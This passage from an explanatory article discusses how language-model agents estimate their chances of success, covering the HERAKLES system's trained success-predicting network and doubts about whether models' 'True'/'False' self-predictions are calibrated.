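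The system passes the language model's internal representation of that prompt's last token to a small added network, which outputs a number between 0 and 1, rather than reading the probability of any word that might follow. Carta and colleagues train this network and an adapter added to the language model on the outcomes of recent attempts. HERAKLES does use the likelihoods of words to choose among the available subgoals, but those likelihoods reflect a preference for an action, not a chance of success.

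Training makes sense here because the small network improves as it plays. It might fail to make a stone pickaxe at first and succeed most of the time later, and the language model can't learn from its original training data which stage the network has reached. The values of the estimates matter as well as their ranking. If a subgoal has an estimated 0.3 chance of success and meets some minimum requirements, the system offers it to the language model about 30% of the time.

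None of these studies tests the most direct method, which is to show a model a task, state that it will succeed, and compare the likelihoods of "True" and "False" before it starts. The marble problems in the section on census records give some reason to doubt that this method would be calibrated without further work, because several chat models put nearly all their probability on the more likely colour even when the odds were almost even. A model that treats "You will solve this task" the same way would answer "True" with near certainty whether its success rate was 60% or 95%.
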